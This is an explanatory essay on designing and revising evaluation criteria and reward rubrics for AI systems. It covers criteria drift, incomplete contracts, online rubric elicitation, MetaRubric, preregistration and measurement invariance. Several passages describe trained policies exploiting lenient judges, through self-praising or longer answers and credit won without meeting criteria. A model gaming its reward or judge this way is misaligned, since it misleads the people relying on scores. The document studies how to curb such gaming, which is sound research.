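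Five participants changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what their criteria are. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging outputs, which is a strong conclusion to draw from nine experienced developers in one short session. The researchers also doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the changes depended on the outputs, but the study was too short to test this.

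Adding a criterion for an unexpected failure repairs a deficiency, but relaxing "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. The participants may have realized that their first standard was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. If they had graded a better model first, they might have kept the stricter standard.

Later work supports both interpretations. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares the criteria that experts and lay users set before and after seeing outputs. Participants expanded their criteria in response to the outputs, but the paper does not establish how much of this was genuine drift and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), a study of another evaluation tool, some users broadened their criteria and others made them more specific.

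Seeing more outputs can also make people's judgments worse. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators graded answers over three rounds and tended to favor dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. They also merged several criteria into a few overall impressions. A designer who rewrote a rubric to match these judgments would add a contaminant.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) measured both effects in rubrics that a system had refined using experts' comments. An AI judge compared them with reference rubrics in six domains. The refined rubrics covered more of the reference criteria, but in some domains they also contained more excessive or inappropriate material. Overall agreement with the reference rubrics improved in four of the six domains.

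The best response to criteria drift is to let it happen in a pilot, then settle the criteria before scoring new outputs. Shankar and colleagues' findings are a good reason to look at some outputs before writing criteria, but they don't rule out settling the criteria before the score counts. However, a pilot can't reveal failures that only later systems will produce.

### No list covers every situation

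A buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The agreement looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use this example to compare rewards with contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long recognized that people can rarely write one, and most of the reasons have an equivalent in reward design:

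| Why contracts have gaps | Equivalent for a reward |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Designers overlook side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Design and engineering are costly |
| A court can't verify some facts | No known training method can handle some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| A court will fill the gaps in a dispute | Someone else will fill the gaps |

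Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable. They argue by analogy, but their first two reasons apply to any written rubric.

The comparison also suggests a reply, because people use incomplete contracts all the time. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box moved across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Courts, customs and the worker's reputation supply an implied term against breaking things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield believe AI systems will need a similar way to consult norms outside their reward. A fixed rule against breaking vases would not be enough, since the boxes might contain medical equipment that someone urgently needs.

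A policy in training has no reputation to protect, so an unwritten rule affects it only if someone turns the rule into a reward. Designers can still decide in advance who will rule on cases that the criteria don't cover. For refunds, this could be two experienced clerks, whose rulings could become criteria in the next version. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze a method in which a person repeatedly updates the proxy. This method resembles planned renegotiation.

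Another way to cover unlisted situations is to reward broader results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a system that tags photographs on a social network and is also rewarded for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. Offensive tags would probably reduce the reward on all three counts, even if nobody had written a criterion against them. This makes the reward less deficient but adds contaminants, because revenue depends on much besides the tags.

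### A fixed rubric becomes outdated during training

The gaps that matter can change as a policy learns. A rubric might be adequate for the answers a model gives at first, but not for answers that praise themselves as highly relevant, a habit that can emerge during training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore add criteria throughout training:

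1. The current policy and a comparison model each write eight answers to a prompt. The comparison model is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the useful differences into new criteria with weights, and merges duplicates. This usually leaves about eight.
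4. The reward for that prompt uses the original criteria and the new ones.

To justify the method, Rezaei and colleagues derive a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training:

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × ‖w_I‖₁.

Here g_U is the update the policy would get from the true reward, and g_R is the one it gets from the rubric. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's answers are to changes in its parameters, and ‖w_I‖₁ is the total weight of the missing criteria. If that total is 6, adding a missing criterion with a weight of 2 lowers the limit by a third. The derivation assumes that everything already in the rubric is correct, so it covers deficiency but not contamination, and a useless new criterion could make the update worse.

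Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with human-written rubrics. The first three columns of the table show win rates against other models' answers after training on general prompts. The last column shows accuracy after training on science and mathematics problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
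| Fixed rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Fixed rubrics plus general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| New criteria, compared with the initial model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| New criteria, compared with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Adding criteria during training gave the best result in every column. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, where the better online variant beat fixed rubrics by 8.6 points, but this lead fell to 3.5 points after the adjustment for length. Fixed rubrics raised the unadjusted win rate by 16.4 points but did not improve the adjusted one, so the model may have learned from them mostly to write longer answers.

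The third row shows the results of adding a set of general requirements to every rubric, something like a catch-all clause in a contract. The results are mixed, and worse on every measure than those from adding criteria for each prompt.

Like other methods that compare answers, this one misses anything that all the answers leave out. The instructions even tell the language model not to propose criteria from its own knowledge.

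### Revising the wording and weights

The wording of a rubric may also need revision as the policy learns to exploit a lenient judge. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0 percent of the criteria it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8 percent. Loose wording is part of the cause. If a criterion says that an answer "considers the patient's location", a judge may accept a remark that guidelines differ between regions. Such a remark is harder to accept if the criterion says that the answer "asks for the patient's location".

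MetaRubric divides training into stages and keeps the rubric fixed within each. Between stages, a language model uses the policy's recent answers to propose clearer wording for an ambiguous criterion. MetaRubric accepts the change only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on separate answers and a review finds that the new wording preserves the original requirement.

It also adjusts the weights. A criterion's weight is ω × exp(τ), where ω depends on how important the criterion is and τ starts at zero. After each stage,

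τ ← τ + η(L − L̄),

where L is how often the policy fails that group of criteria, L̄ is the average over all groups, and η sets the size of the step. If the policy fails one group 60 percent of the time and the average is 40 percent, an η of 0.5 raises that group's weight by about 11 percent. Limits on τ keep optional criteria from outweighing essential ones.

MetaRubric raised the accuracy of three small models on PubMedQA, a test on medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points compared with ordinary training under a fixed judge. On the hardest part of HealthBench, the gains were 2.5 to 3.2 points. It did less well against other training algorithms. With Qwen3-8B, it beat the best of them on PubMedQA by 0.2 points, or one question in 500.

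The best evidence for revising criteria comes from a version of the method that froze their wording and weights but kept everything else. On HealthBench, the 4-billion-parameter model scored about 9.9 with this version, compared with 13.0 with the full method and 10.6 with ordinary training. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Fan and Yoon also trained a new model on the final rubric from the start, and it scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. They suggest that the revisions help because each one follows the policy's current mistakes. If so, the final rubric doesn't necessarily describe a good answer any better than the earlier versions, and a benchmark's designers shouldn't adopt it just because training ended with it.

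MetaRubric can't add a missing requirement, because every revision has to preserve the original ones. It mainly reduces contamination from undeserved credit, while Rezaei and colleagues' method mainly reduces deficiency.

Better wording also helps only if the judge responds to it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations but kept the answers the same. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it reversed it in only 16.8 percent of pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2 percent with answers from LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, though the researchers checked the pairs by hand.

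### How to keep revisions honest

Designers who revise criteria after seeing results can choose the ones that favor their own system. Suppose two AI agents handle refunds. Agent A scores 90 for decisions and 60 for data protection, while agent B scores 75 and 80. A has the higher overall score only if decisions get more than about 57 percent of the weight. A company that sells A could sincerely persuade itself that 60 percent is reasonable.

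Having more versions of a rubric to choose from makes this worse. If agents A and B are equally good, and each of five independent versions has an even chance of scoring A higher than B, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one version scores A higher.

Advance registration limits this freedom. In clinical trials, researchers file a dated plan before they see the results, stating which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyze them. After the pilot but before the main comparison, a benchmark's designers could similarly publish the criteria, the weights and the rule for choosing a winner. They could still add a criterion later, but readers would know that it came after the results.

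Versioning the criteria makes later changes visible. Each version needs a number, a date and a reason for the change. Designers should also score the old systems again under the new version, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a rise in scores comes from better systems or from easier criteria. Reporting the new results under both versions shows how much the revision contributed.

Human graders can apply the same written criteria differently over time. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrects for this by having people rate the same control ideas in two waves. If a grader gives the control ideas an average of 6 in the first wave and 5 in the second, the analyst adds 1 point to that grader's other ratings from the second wave. This works if the grader has become stricter by the same amount about everything, but not if the change affects only some kinds of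 output.

Neither registration nor versioning improves bad criteria. A company can register a rubric that ignores data protection and follow it perfectly. Registration also works better for a benchmark than for a reward that changes during training, because designers can't list that reward's future criteria. They can instead register the procedure for revising criteria, including who or what proposes changes, which answers they hold back for testing, and which requirements no revision may remove. MetaRubric's rules are a partial example.

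### Should there be one criterion or several?

All of this assumes there is a task to write criteria for. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything. The museum has rooms for arbitrary categories such as carrots and tall things, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

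Raji and colleagues use ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as examples. In ImageNet, 45 percent of the pictures came from the United States and about 1 percent each from China and India. GLUE's designers asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and chose among them partly for practical reasons such as licensing. They ended up with a small set of English tasks, most of which involve comparing pairs of sentences. Raji and colleagues don't think adding more tasks would solve the problem, because any finite collection reflects somebody's choice of what matters. They recommend benchmarks for specific tasks in a known context, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions.

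One could respond that models that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others, as Kearns found on BIG-Bench Hard, so an average over many tasks carries some information about tasks outside the set. But an average can hide important failures. Raji and colleagues quote Kiri Wagstaff, who notes that 80 percent accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone who plans to eat a mushroom may want 99 percent or more.

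Personnel psychologists had a similar dispute about workers. Supporters of a single composite argued that an employer has to decide whom to hire, so somebody must combine the parts of performance into one judgment. In 1950 Brogden and Taylor proposed using dollars as the common unit. Opponents replied that very different workers can have the same total, and that a test may predict one part of the job well and another badly, as the Marine Corps's aptitude score did. In 1963 Marvin Dunnette urged psychologists to stop looking for a single criterion.

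Frank Schmidt and Leon Kaplan reviewed the dispute in 1971 and concluded that a composite suits a practical decision, while separate criteria suit research into why people perform as they do. For AI systems, designers can therefore publish separate scores and let each user combine them, since a hospital and a games company may reasonably weight the same results differently. Separate scores are harder to use in training, which usually needs a single reward, so its designers have to choose a combination.

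Users who can't state their weights may still be able to compare examples. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a method that asks people which of two outputs they prefer and keeps every set of weights that fits their choices. If the staff's choices fit weights of 30 to 50 percent on decisions, agent B wins under all of them. If the range is 40 to 70 percent, the choices don't determine a winner, and the shop should report both scores. Sometimes no weights fit a person's choices, which means a weighted sum doesn't describe their judgment.

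### Tests made for people

Designers sometimes avoid choosing criteria by borrowing a test for people, such as a bar exam or an intelligence test. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) argue that the scores can't be assumed to mean the same thing for a language model. Comparing two groups on a trait requires measurement invariance, meaning that members with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers in both groups. Researchers can test this by fitting a factor model to each group separately. If the loadings differ, the questions don't reflect the trait in the same way in both groups. Test designers check for invariance between groups of people, but few have checked for it between people and AI systems.

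Personality test scores can mislead. The tests often include reversed questions, where agreeing lowers the score instead of raising it. On a scale of 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to every question scores 4 on ordinary questions and 2 on reversed ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, the model averages 3, which is close to the human average on many traits, even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

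Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. They cite Moritz Hardt, who argues that rankings often carry over to new test sets even when the scores change. But they object to treating benchmark scores as measures of humanlike traits, and they want researchers to develop trait definitions and tests specific to AI.

The objection is weaker when the criterion is a piece of work. A refund is correct or incorrect regardless of who decides it, so a shop doesn't need measurement invariance to count correct refunds. But the shop would need more evidence to infer that an agent can run the refund desk from its score on a customer service exam. Like the job descriptions that Prunty and colleagues discuss, the exam may leave out basic abilities that people are assumed to have, which would make it a deficient criterion for an AI system.

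### What to fix early

The four objections apply to some parts of a set of criteria more than to others:

| Part | When to fix it | What would justify a change |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the score | Before design | A new use, which needs its own claim |
| Forbidden outcomes | Before design | A harm or exception that nobody foresaw |
| Rules for making changes | Before any results | Evidence that the rules let bad changes through |
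| Wording | After a pilot | Graders interpret it differently |
| List of known failures | After a pilot | A system fails in a new way |
| Weights | After a pilot, before comparing systems | New evidence about the harm or benefit |

During grading, Shankar and colleagues observed changes in what counted as a good list of names, not in why anyone wanted the list. Purpose is therefore probably more stable than the wording of criteria, though designers may still learn from a pilot that they chose the wrong task.

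Forbidden outcomes can also have exceptions. A shop may forbid its agent from revealing one customer's address to another, then find that a customer who sent a refunded gift needs to confirm where it went. If each grader decides separately whether to allow this, the scores will depend on the grader. The shop should decide once, add any exception to the next version of the criteria, and rescore the earlier replies.
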